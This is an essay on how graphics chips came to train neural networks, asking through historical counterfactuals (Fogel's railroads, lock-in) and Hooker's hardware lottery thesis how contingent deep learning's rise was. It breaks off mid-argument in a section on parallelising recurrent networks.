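# Counterfactual histories of deep learning hardware and what they imply for AI timelines

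## How chips made for video games came to train neural networks

In deep learning, a program called a neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers come out right. Today's chatbots and image generators all use it. The method needs an enormous amount of arithmetic, and from about 2010 researchers got that arithmetic cheaply from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies such as Nvidia and ATI had designed and sold to draw video game graphics. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to a lot of data at once, whereas a computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, runs one or a few streams of varied instructions quickly.

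Nobody designed the early graphics cards for neural networks, which raises counterfactual questions about what would have happened if some earlier event had gone differently. How much did AI progress depend on the games market and similar accidents? If the cards had not existed, what would researchers have used instead, and how much later? Should the answers change forecasts of AI progress, or views on whether slowing a particular technology is worthwhile?

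### What training a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In the notation of Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, slightly simplified, neuron k computes

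x_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ik y_i, and then y_k = f(x_k),

where the y_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ik are the weights and b_k is the bias. Krizhevsky used the logistic curve f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1.

A sum of products like this is an inner product, and a layer needs one for every neuron. Suppose a layer has M neurons and N inputs. Write the weights as a table W with M rows and N columns, and set the inputs for L different examples side by side as the columns of a table X. The layer's work on the whole group of examples is then a single matrix multiplication with the biases added on:

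Z = WX + B.

Each entry of Z comes from one row of W and one column of X. The multiplication takes M × N × L multiply-and-add steps, while the program evaluates the curve f only M × L times. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with 12.11 million weights and 7,510 neurons, so passing one image through it takes about 12 million multiplications and 7,510 evaluations of the curve.

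To train the network, the program compares its answer with the correct one, expresses the difference as an error E, and calculates how much E would change if each weight moved slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one sweep from the top layer down. If D is the table of slopes of E with respect to the totals Z in some layer, then the slopes for that layer's weights are DXᵀ, where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. The program also calculates WᵀD, multiplies it entry by entry by the steepness of the curve in the layer below, and passes the result down to that layer. DXᵀ and WᵀD are both matrix multiplications, and each takes as much arithmetic as the forward one. The program then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers E and moves on to the next examples. A training step therefore takes roughly three matrix multiplications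 per layer, and training repeats the step a great many times.

The mathematics used to train neural networks is much older than the chips. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces efficient backpropagation to a 1970 master's thesis, its first use on neural networks to 1981, and its popularity to a 1986 paper.

Networks that process images usually add one more operation, convolution. Instead of connecting each neuron to the entire picture, the program slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across it and computes an inner product at every position. In Krizhevsky's 2009 network, the filters covered 8 × 8 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, and convolutions took 90% of the training time. Convolution can also be rearranged into matrix multiplication. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) "unrolled"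 the convolution by copying the patch of image under each filter position into a row of a large matrix, which they could then multiply by a matrix of filters. This method works for both the forward pass and backpropagation. It wastes memory, because neighbouring patches overlap and the same pixel is copied many times, but it lets a programmer use the fastest matrix routine available.

### Why drawing a scene needs similar arithmetic

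Game software describes a three-dimensional scene as a mass of triangles. It stores the position of each triangle's corners as four numbers per corner, and to turn an object or move the camera, the computer multiplies every corner's position by a 4 × 4 matrix. The computer then calculates a colour for each pixel inside each triangle. A colour is also four numbers (red, green, blue and opacity), and its brightness depends partly on the inner product of the direction the surface faces and the direction of the light. Redrawing a modest screen of 1024 × 768 pixels 60 times a second requires at least 47 million of these pixel calculations every second.

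Schmidhuber points out that rendering convincing virtual worlds and training neural networks both need fast matrix and vector multiplication. The similarity is looser than that suggests, because graphics software multiplies a huge number of tiny matrices, while a neural network multiplies a few big ones. The closer similarity is that both jobs consist of many calculations that don't depend on each other. A chip can compute the colour of one pixel without first computing its neighbour's, and any entry of a matrix product without first computing the others.

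A CPU makes poor use of that independence. Its designers devote much of the chip to finishing a single stream of instructions quickly. They include large caches (fast memories that hold recently used data), circuits that guess which way a program will branch, and circuits that reorder instructions to avoid waiting. GPU designers use that area for arithmetic units and have groups of units share one stream of instructions. They also give the chip a much wider connection to its memory. Some delays remain, so the chip keeps thousands of small tasks ready and works on one while another waits for data.

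Cireşan and colleagues used a computer with an Intel Core 2 Quad CPU and an Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card. The CPU had four cores, each able to process four numbers at once with special instructions. The graphics card had 240 arithmetic units, in 30 groups of eight, and could read about 100 gigabytes a second from its own memory. The training images took up almost 50 megabytes, too much for any CPU cache of the day, so a CPU would have had to keep fetching them from slower memory.

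A GPU runs tasks in groups, and it slows down when an "if" in the program sends tasks in the same group different ways, because the group has to work through both branches in turn. Krizhevsky took care to write code in which this never happened. Neural network training happens to need very few such choices, unlike most everyday software.

### From graphics cards to AlexNet

The 3D cards of the late 1990s were fixed-function devices. *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025) describes their hardwired stages for moving triangles, lighting them and covering them with images called textures. Programmers could feed data through these stages but could not make the card do a new kind of calculation. That changed from about 2001, when manufacturers introduced programmable shaders, short programs that the card runs once for every corner of a triangle or once for every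 pixel. The cards also gained proper support for decimal numbers. By 2003, two research groups had independently used GPUs to solve general problems in linear algebra faster than CPUs could.

To run a neural network on a graphics card, programmers had to express the computation as drawing a picture. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this for a network that searched images for text. They stored the weights W and the inputs X as two textures and had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. They set up the rectangle's corners so that the pixel in row i and column j would look up row i of W and column j of X. The pixel shader computed the inner product of the two and stored the result as that pixel's colour. A second drawing pass added the biases and applied the activation function. The network was tiny, with an 11 × 11 pixel window and 30 neurons in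 each hidden layer. It ran about 20 times faster than on a CPU, even though the card spent nearly nine-tenths of its time creating the textures rather than doing arithmetic.

Oh and Jung, who often get credit for the first neural network on a GPU, used the card only to run a network, not to train one. They also may not have been first, since Gauntt (2010) discusses other early versions by Bohn and by Rolfes, and Rolfes's dates from 2004, the same year as theirs.

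In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a two-layer neural network on handwritten digits, using about twenty different shaders for the forward pass, backpropagation and weight updates. The graphics language did not let a shader pass a running total from one pixel to the next, so they had to break each inner product into partial products and add these up in several further passes. Moving data was also slow, particularly from the graphics card back to the CPU, so they kept the weights on the card and sent over training images in groups of 1,000.

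Steinkraus and colleagues had more trouble with precision than with speed. An ATI Radeon X800 calculated with 24-bit numbers, so rounding lost part of the many tiny corrections that training adds to each weight. The trained network made about twice as many errors as one trained on a CPU. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, which used 32 bits, matched the CPU's accuracy and trained the largest network about three times as fast. The researchers had considered other learning methods popular at the time, including support vector machines and decision trees, but dropped them because those methods needed too much access to memory. They liked the cards because high-end ones sold for $200 to $500 and the next generation would run the same code faster. A year later, Chellapilla and colleagues put a convolutional network on a GPU, still using pixel shaders.

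Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007, aiming it more at scientists and engineers than at AI researchers. This programming system let people write for the GPU in something close to C, an ordinary programming language, without having to express their calculations as operations on triangles and textures. The programmer writes one small routine and states how many copies of it should run. Krizhevsky's routine for convolution ran in blocks of 256 copies, with each block applying one filter to one image. He trimmed the network's output from 33 × 33 to 32 × 32 numbers because GPUs handle multiples of 32 better, an early and very small example of a researcher fitting the network to the chip. After 20 minutes of training, his network correctly sorted 58% of test images into ten classes, compared with about 65% that he had reached with other methods.

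A stronger result came in 2010 from Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland. They tested their network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used to compare methods for more than a decade. Many specialists then believed that networks with many layers needed special preparation, such as training the layers one at a time before using backpropagation. Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network with five hidden layers using only backpropagation, running it on a GTX 280 for 114.5 hours. The network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best earlier method.

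They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they also stretched, rotated and warped the training images before every pass, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Schmidhuber, a member of the team, gives an error rate of 0.95% for a version that only shifted the images slightly. But the GPU sped up the warping too. In 2011 the same group won a traffic sign recognition contest with convolutional networks on GPUs, with an error rate of 0.56%, about half that of human test subjects.

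These were small images in narrow domains, and most researchers in computer vision paid more attention to ImageNet, a yearly competition with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry averaged the answers of several networks, but a single network got about 18% wrong, which would still have won easily.

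Krizhevsky trained each network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which had sold for about $500 each at launch. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split it between them. Training took five to six days and went through the photographs about 90 times. One forward pass took about 1.43 billion FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers), and backpropagation took about twice as much. Repeated 108 million times, the two add up to roughly 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The cards would have finished in under two days at their theoretical top speed, so they ran at around 30% of it. The Toronto group expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets.

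After 2012, Nvidia began to design for its new customers. Peddie describes how it added faster arithmetic at lower precision, which is good enough for most of training, and then Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add up the results. Meanwhile, Google had built its own chip for neural networks, the TPU.

Games are now a minor part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centres supplied $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists the other $8.2 billion under Nvidia's Edge Computing division, so cards for gamers brought in at most about 7% of revenue.

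## What it means to call a technology's history contingent

The claim that AI depended on gaming can mean that deep learning would never have arrived without 3D games, or only that it would have arrived later. It can also mean that the field would have centred on different kinds of networks, or on something other than networks. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

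The claim that deep learning would never have arrived without GPUs is the hardest to support, because it requires showing that there would never have been another way to get cheap arithmetic. A single workable alternative would refute it. To support the claim that it would have arrived later, one needs to estimate how much more the same training would have cost on other available hardware, how fast that hardware was improving, and whether anyone would have paid the higher price in the meantime. To support the claim that it would have taken another form, one needs to know which methods suited graphics chips and whether the neglected ones would have done well on other machines, which is the subject of Sara Hooker's hardware lottery thesis. A measured speed advantage for GPUs is directly relevant to the claim about delay, but it is little evidence that a rival method would have won.

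### Contingency as sensitivity

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed in *Historical contingency* (1997) that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and the less necessary it is. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, illustrates the idea with Arthur Eddington's 1919 observation of starlight bending around the sun. The observation required an eclipse, so worse weather that day would have prevented it.

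On this definition, contingency differs from chance. An outcome with ordinary causes is contingent if a slight change in those causes would have prevented it. An outcome that came about by luck may still be close to necessary if many other chance events would have produced the same result.

Bakaiev (2019), in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, connects how determined an event appears with how specifically one describes it. AlexNet's win in 2012, on two GTX 580 cards, was fragile, because a different thesis topic for one student might have prevented it. The broader outcome, that somebody would train a neural network that beat other methods at recognising photographs at some point before 2030, looks much more robust. Two people who disagree about whether deep learning was inevitable may have different descriptions in mind. Ben-Menahem accepts in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical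 Reasoning* (2016) that counterfactuals are sensitive to description, but holds that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them.

### How historians test a counterfactual

Many historians distrust what-if questions, which E. H. Carr called parlour games, but those who ask them follow fairly definite rules. The philosopher Julian Reiss reconstructs these rules in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*. Historians change as little of the past as they can, and they choose a change that conditions at the time made likely. In one of Reiss's examples, Yuen Foong Khong studies whether Britain could have stood up to Hitler in 1938. Khong asks whether one of three known hawks, including Winston Churchill, could have been prime minister, and finds that this was quite possible. He does not imagine a defiant Neville Chamberlain, because too much else about Chamberlain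 and his cabinet would have had to be different.

A counterfactual also has to specify what caused the change. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread. If he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Graphics chips raise the same problem. If nobody had wanted 3D games, CPUs might have improved much as they did. If the games never appeared because chip manufacturing had stalled, CPUs would have stalled too, and researchers would have had neither graphics cards nor the faster CPUs they could have used instead.

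After choosing what to change, a historian must work out what people would have done instead, which Virmajoki (2024) argues is harder. The principle used to work this out must not undo the change itself. The best-known violation is the suggestion, attributed to the economic historian Robert Fogel, that without railroads Americans would have invented the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars 50 years early should also predict railroads. Similarly, a historian who removes GPUs by supposing that nobody saw a use for massively parallel chips cannot then suppose that a start-up built one for neural networks the following year.

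### Fogel's railroads

*A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (Fogel, 1962) is nevertheless the best model for measuring how much a technology mattered. It showed that historians were wrong to conclude that America could not have grown as it did without railroads just because railroads had taken most of the freight from canals and rivers by 1890. Suppose a Chicago wheat merchant makes nine cents a bushel, and rail is two cents a bushel cheaper than water. Switching to rail raises his profit by 22%, so he and everyone like him will switch. Yet the whole country saves only $3.3 million, in an economy of about $12 billion. When everyone adopts a technology, as AI laboratories have adopted GPUs, that shows it was better than the next-best substitute, but not by how much.

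To find out how much, Fogel calculated what he called the social saving, the extra cost of doing without the technology exactly what people did with it. In slightly altered notation from Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*,

social saving = (c_without − c_with) × Q,

where c is the cost per unit and Q is the quantity people used once they had the technology.

Fogel applied this to grain and meat shipped from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890, and his answer depended almost entirely on what would have replaced the railroads. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by train. With wagons as the only alternative, he estimated that railroads saved roughly $4 billion, over a third of national product, and that losing this saving would have set the economy back two decades.

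But most of the cities at both ends lay on navigable water. Boats charged less per mile than trains, so freight charges would have been $38 million lower by water, even over the longer routes. Fogel then added the costs that the rates left out: $6 million for lost cargo, $16 million for transferring goods between vessels, $20 million for wagons to towns off the water, and $18 million for canals and river works that taxpayers had funded. He also estimated the cost of slow boats and frozen canals, which others had treated as obviously decisive. Merchants could have coped by keeping an extra half-year's stock in the eastern cities, at $48 million a year. After subtracting the savings on freight, the total comes to $70 million, or 0.6% of national product. Fogel called it about 1%, and estimated that a loss of that size would have delayed the economy by about three months.

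Fogel's 1964 book extended his estimate to local farm freight and, more crudely, to other goods. Leunig puts the book's upper limit for all freight, excluding passengers, at 4.7% of national product. In a review essay, Lance Davis summarizes the book as concluding that, without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year. That three-month delay fits the lower estimates better than the upper limit, because at Fogel's own rate of three months per 1%, 4.7% is a delay of more than a year.

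The main objection is that Fogel counted only the cost of transport. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also lets other industries grow and become more efficient as a result, and suggested that the true benefit might be ten times the social saving. Leunig points out that David named no such industries, but offers the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue would have been of little use without fast, reliable delivery.

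In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate a related effect from county census data on manufacturing. Many factories produced less than was efficient, perhaps because they had trouble borrowing or kept their prices high, so each extra dollar of labour and materials would have yielded more than a dollar of output. Railroads led them to expand. With the population held fixed, they estimate that removing the railroads would have lowered national productivity in 1890 by 5.5%, on top of the 2.7% loss they take from Fogel for transport. The estimate rises to 27% if fewer people would have moved to the United States as a result. The 5,000 miles of extra canals that Fogel imagined as a replacement would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

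This objection matters for AI because a comparison of chip speeds leaves out how cheap graphics cards probably changed which experiments researchers ran, not just what they cost. The cards let students try things that no committee would have funded, and good results then drew in people and money.

Fogel's formula can also overstate the gain, because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. Leunig calculates that when a price falls tenfold and buyers keep spending the same total, the real gain is only 26% of the social saving. Nobody would have run today's training jobs at 2005 CPU prices, so calculating the social saving from those prices would produce an enormous figure with very little meaning.

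### Simultaneous invention and lock-in

Unlike canals in 1890, some of the substitutes for graphics chips did not yet exist when researchers would have needed them, so one also has to judge whether somebody would have invented them.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions do not depend on a single inventor and are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) quotes their examples of five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad. Robert Merton took up the subject in 1961. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated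 and enough investigators are working on the problem.

The condition about tools matters most. All six inventors of the electric railroad already had railroads and electric motors, so we cannot infer from their number how long the invention would have taken if motors had come late. The early history of neural networks on graphics cards is similar. Several programmers tried the idea within a few years of the first programmable cards, so given the cards, it was not contingent on any one programmer. This does not show whether anyone would have made similar chips without gamers to buy them.

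Economists who study lock-in give accidents a larger role. In 1985, Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an early choice that persisted because typists had learned it and employers wanted trained typists. Brian Arthur published a general model in 1989. Suppose each existing user of a system adds r to its value for the next buyer, and a buyer prefers system A to system B by d. That buyer will still choose B if B leads by more than d/r users. If buyers with different tastes arrive in random order, one system eventually gets so far ahead that everyone chooses it. Which system wins depends on who arrived early, and it need not be the better one.

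The keyboard is weak evidence for that last point. The US Navy reportedly raised typists' output by about 74% with a rival layout designed by August Dvorak, but the Library of Congress (2023) notes that Dvorak was then the Navy's own efficiency expert. The government held another trial in 1956 and stayed with QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%, which may well be too small to justify retraining. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), they accept as obvious that the past influences the future, but reject the stronger claim that it traps people in choices that are no longer appropriate.

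If QWERTY and Dvorak are about equally good, early accidents could still have decided between them, and the choice would then be contingent even though neither layout was much better. Similarly, deep learning might have taken another form that was no better. The literatures on simultaneous invention and lock-in also conflict less than they seem to. Simultaneous invention is evidence about whether a technology gets invented at all, while lock-in concerns which version spreads, so the same technology can show both.

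### Four altered worlds

"Without gaming" is too vague to test. The four worlds below each make one change and keep as much as possible of the rest.

| World | What changes | What stays | What researchers could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3D games never find a mass market. Only professional users, such as engineers and film studios, buy 3D hardware. | CPUs and chip manufacturing improve as they did. | CPUs, expensive professional graphics hardware, chips built for neural networks |
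| B | Games sell as they did, but graphics chips stay unprogrammable after 2001. | The games market and the graphics companies | CPUs, chips built for neural networks |
| C | Graphics chips become programmable, but Nvidia never releases CUDA. | The chips and their arithmetic | Pixel shaders, or another company's programming system |
| D | Graphics chips sell well and are programmable, but their arithmetic is useless for neural networks. | The games market, the companies and their programming tools | CPUs, chips built for neural networks |

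World C requires the smallest change to history, a different decision at one company. Its fallback is also the best documented, since researchers were already training networks with pixel shaders before CUDA came out. World A requires a much larger change, and it generously assumes that chip manufacturing would have advanced at the same pace. If gamers' money helped to pay for better factories, removing it would also have slowed improvements in CPUs, and the delay would be longer.

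World D breaks the historians' rule about likely changes, because no company ever decided that graphics and neural networks should need similar arithmetic. The nearest real case is the ATI card whose 24-bit arithmetic was too coarse to train a network well. Virmajoki (2020) defends such far-fetched changes because they can still reveal what an outcome depended on. In world D, the graphics companies keep their revenue and engineers and lose only the lucky match between the two kinds of arithmetic. In world A, they lose the revenue too. If deep learning would have come much sooner in D than in A, then games mattered mainly because they paid for the graphics industry.

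## The hardware lottery argument and its critics

An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker, then at Google, introduced the phrase in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which combines computer history with a warning about the present.

Sara Hooker starts by observing that people don't believe in a computing idea until it runs on a machine. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but he had trouble making parts precise enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered its main concepts a century later, when they could use vacuum tubes from radio and radar equipment.

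AI researchers have had little influence over the machines they use. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is profitable only if the need for it lasts more than three years. Chip companies therefore build for a large market outside research, or for methods that have already succeeded. Researchers take the hardware as given and work on ideas that run well on it. If this is right, an idea's success or failure is weak evidence of its merit.

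How weak depends on how often a worse idea would have won. Winning multiplies the odds that an idea is better than its rival by

P(it wins | it is better) / P(it wins | it is worse).

Suppose an idea that suits the hardware would win 95% of the time if it were better than its rivals and 60% of the time if it were worse. Its victory would then multiply the odds that it is better by only about 1.6. Hooker offers historical cases but doesn't estimate these probabilities, so the argument depends heavily on how good the cases are.

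### The lost decades

Hooker's main example is the neural network. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and notes that researchers had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. Most of the field accepted deep networks only about three decades later. She blames the gap largely on CPUs, which fetch data from memory through a single channel, and large matrix multiplications quickly fill that channel. Engineers did build neural network chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving the chips. The delay ended in the early 2000s with what she calls a "hardware fluke", the GPU.

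Software had a similar effect, and on this account symbolic AI won an earlier lottery. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, in which people write down knowledge as explicit facts and rules. They favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited that work very well but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hooker goes too far when she writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs simply wasn't possible. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the 1989 convolutional network in her own chronology long before anyone used a GPU. CPUs made training slow, and how much they delayed deep learning depends on how slow it was. Researchers also lacked large collections of labelled images, and many did not yet believe that backpropagation alone could train deep networks, which Cireşan and colleagues later showed it could. Faster chips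 in 1995 would not have directly changed their minds, but would have made the idea easier to test.

### Capsule networks

Hooker's more recent example of an idea held back by hardware is capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton first got working in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers instead of a neuron's single number. The list can be pictured as an arrow whose length represents the probability that some object or part is in the image, and whose direction represents properties such as position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules above it, and a procedure called routing strengthens the connections where predictions agree. The inventors hoped the network would work out which parts belong to which objects and still recognise an object from a new viewpoint.

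In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) reported that capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but not on GPUs and TPUs. Programmers get high speed from these chips by hand-tuning code for a few common operations, and capsules need different ones. Automatic tools can generate the missing code, but after an hour's search, one tool's code for an ordinary convolution was still about eight times too slow. In another case, the search took about 17 minutes to beat hand-written code, but a full network contains many such pieces. The easiest workaround was to rearrange the calculation into operations the software already supported, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary.

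The chips may not have been the main obstacle. Capsules need many small matrix multiplications instead of one big one, and so does graphics. Barham and Isard put much of the blame on inflexible code libraries and on systems researchers who kept improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks.

Another, simpler explanation for why capsules never caught on is that they scale poorly. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions on small image collections and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes. In one set of networks with 16 capsules per layer, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to fewer than two targets on average, almost regardless of the image. By the fourth layer only about six of the 16 were still active, because the corrections from backpropagation were too small to train the rest. The best capsule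 network they knew of classified about 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

These faults appeared in small experiments, where slow code matters least. A better kind of capsule might still exist, and experiments that needed fewer resources might have helped somebody find it. But capsules are a poor example of a superior idea that lost for lack of suitable hardware. They show only that uncommon methods take more resources to pursue.

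### Delay or diversion

Hooker presents neural networks as both losers and winners of the hardware lottery. In her account of the lost decades, CPUs held back a good idea until GPUs ended the delay. In her capsule networks example, GPUs and TPUs favor today's networks over rivals that might have been better. The first is a delay reading and the second is a diversion reading. Both can be partly true, but they imply different histories.

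World A above has no mass market for 3D games. On the delay reading, researchers there spend longer on symbolic systems and other methods, and deep learning takes over when another source of cheap parallel arithmetic appears. AI as a whole arrives later and looks much the same. On the diversion reading, the lack of graphics cards means another method could take deep learning's place, and AI may arrive no later.

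The two readings also lead to different expectations about the future. If neural networks were a good idea that needed more computing power, they should keep their lead on any fast parallel chip, as they have on Google's TPUs. If they won because they suited GPUs, rival methods should catch up once they have suitable hardware, well-tuned software and comparable effort behind them.

Steinkraus and colleagues passed over support vector machines and decision trees, which suited GPUs badly, and this is a small piece of evidence for diversion. The strongest recent claims concern the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and soon became the standard design for language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw information from the tokens before it, and during training a chip can do this for every token in a passage at once. *On the Spatiotemporal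 Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) says the transformer won because it turns all computation into matrix multiplication, which makes up for its inefficient learning from examples.

*LENS* (2026) points out that two standard steps in a transformer, softmax and layer normalisation, do not reduce to matrix multiplication, so chip designers have to provide extra circuits for them or run them on existing ones. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) defends a milder version of the diversion reading. It argues that the lottery made some designs cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but that this does not prove the neglected ones were better.

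Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers can at least time the same network on a CPU and a GPU to estimate how long hardware delayed an idea, but it is harder to show that hardware diverted the field from a workable method, because someone has to make the neglected method work.

### Winning on merit

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) predates Hooker's essay and makes the best-known argument that deep learning deserved to win. Sutton observed that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-crafted ones. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed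 the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

The last example counts against crediting learning's whole success to GPUs, because there were no GPUs in the 1970s. The 1997 chess program also ran on its own special hardware. Sutton's pattern held across several kinds of machine, so it probably isn't due to just one of them.

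But Sutton compares general methods with hand-crafted ones. His examples do not show which of two general methods should win, such as a transformer and another network that also learns everything from data. He also treats computation as one commodity that gets steadily cheaper. GPUs made large, regular batches of arithmetic much cheaper but did less for methods that access memory irregularly. A method that needs a kind of computation the available hardware has not made cheap could lose even if it would have made better use of an equally large budget.

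Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind took up this dispute in 2025 on Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the computer architects' association ACM SIGARCH. They concede to Sutton's side that deep learning may have "won fair and square", and that concentrating on one type of chip lets everybody's improvements add up. But they reply that the uniformity could be hiding the lottery. Chips make certain methods more efficient to run, those methods come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Other kinds of hardware have no users because software doesn't support them, and without users nobody writes the software.

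The hardware lottery argument explains how a better method could stay hidden, but it is not evidence that one exists, because we would also see few rivals if the present methods were simply the best. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg add that doubling the computation lowers a model's error measure by only about 5%, which they take as a reason to look for other methods. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because small reductions in this measure have accompanied large gains in what models can do.

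### The cost of leaving the beaten path

Hooker argues that chips built specially for neural networks make matters worse because other approaches become harder to try. Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, tried to measure part of this difficulty in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They picked 63 to 65 functions from each of the three main programming libraries for neural networks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, combining the most heavily used functions with a random selection from every level of popularity. They ran the libraries' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU, and counted how many functions failed partly or completely.

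| Library | Functions failing on the GPU | Functions failing on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. One sorting function slowed from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, while ordinary two-dimensional convolution took only about 1.5 times as long. By contrast, 91.8% of JAX functions ran faster on the TPU.

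The timings probably exaggerate the problem. The tests were short, so startup and data-transfer delays took up a larger share of the time than they would in a training run that lasts for weeks. The failures were real, but the most common reason was that nobody had written the code for that function on that chip. JAX's designers had the TPU in mind, and their library worked almost perfectly on both GPUs and TPUs.

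On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's top 20 functions failed, about the same as for the whole sample, although Mince and colleagues had expected popular functions to fail less often than obscure ones. The study is good evidence that changing chips was difficult in 2023, even for people using common functions. It provides less evidence on whether unusual ideas are harder to move than ordinary ones, as the hardware lottery argument requires.

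Google has since worked to close the gap. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) announced software for running PyTorch natively on TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the software was still in private beta in early September, with an open-source release expected around mid-October. This took years even though Google owns the chips and had an obvious interest in attracting PyTorch's users. An academic with an odd idea would struggle to pay for similar work.

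Chip designers do adapt when an idea looks promising. In 2020 Hooker noted two ways of shrinking networks that hardware then supported badly: removing individual weights, and storing different weights at different precision. She predicted that the next few generations of chips would correct this, and the first designs to help with removed weights were already on sale. A wait of one or two chip generations delays an idea but hardly excludes it permanently. However, chips take two to three years to develop, while algorithms change within weeks or months, a mismatch Yazdanbakhsh (2025) describes in *Beyond Moore's Law*. He worries about methods such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. An idea that shows its worth in a small, slow experiment can get hardware support later, but one whose benefits appear only at great scale may never get the chance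 to show them.

### Rivals to the transformer on today's chips

Since 2025, several groups have run the kind of test that the diversion reading calls for, mostly with recurrent networks. These were the leading language models before the transformer. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory h according to a rule

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the current token. Step 1,000 has to wait for step 999, so most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle. If any method lost because it did not fit parallel chips, this one is a good candidate.

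Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way round the waiting. Their program guesses the memory at every step, replaces f near each guess with a straight-line approximation, solves for all the steps together, and repeats with the improved guesses. The approximate problem is easier because each step has the form h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t, and two steps in a row combine into one of the same form:

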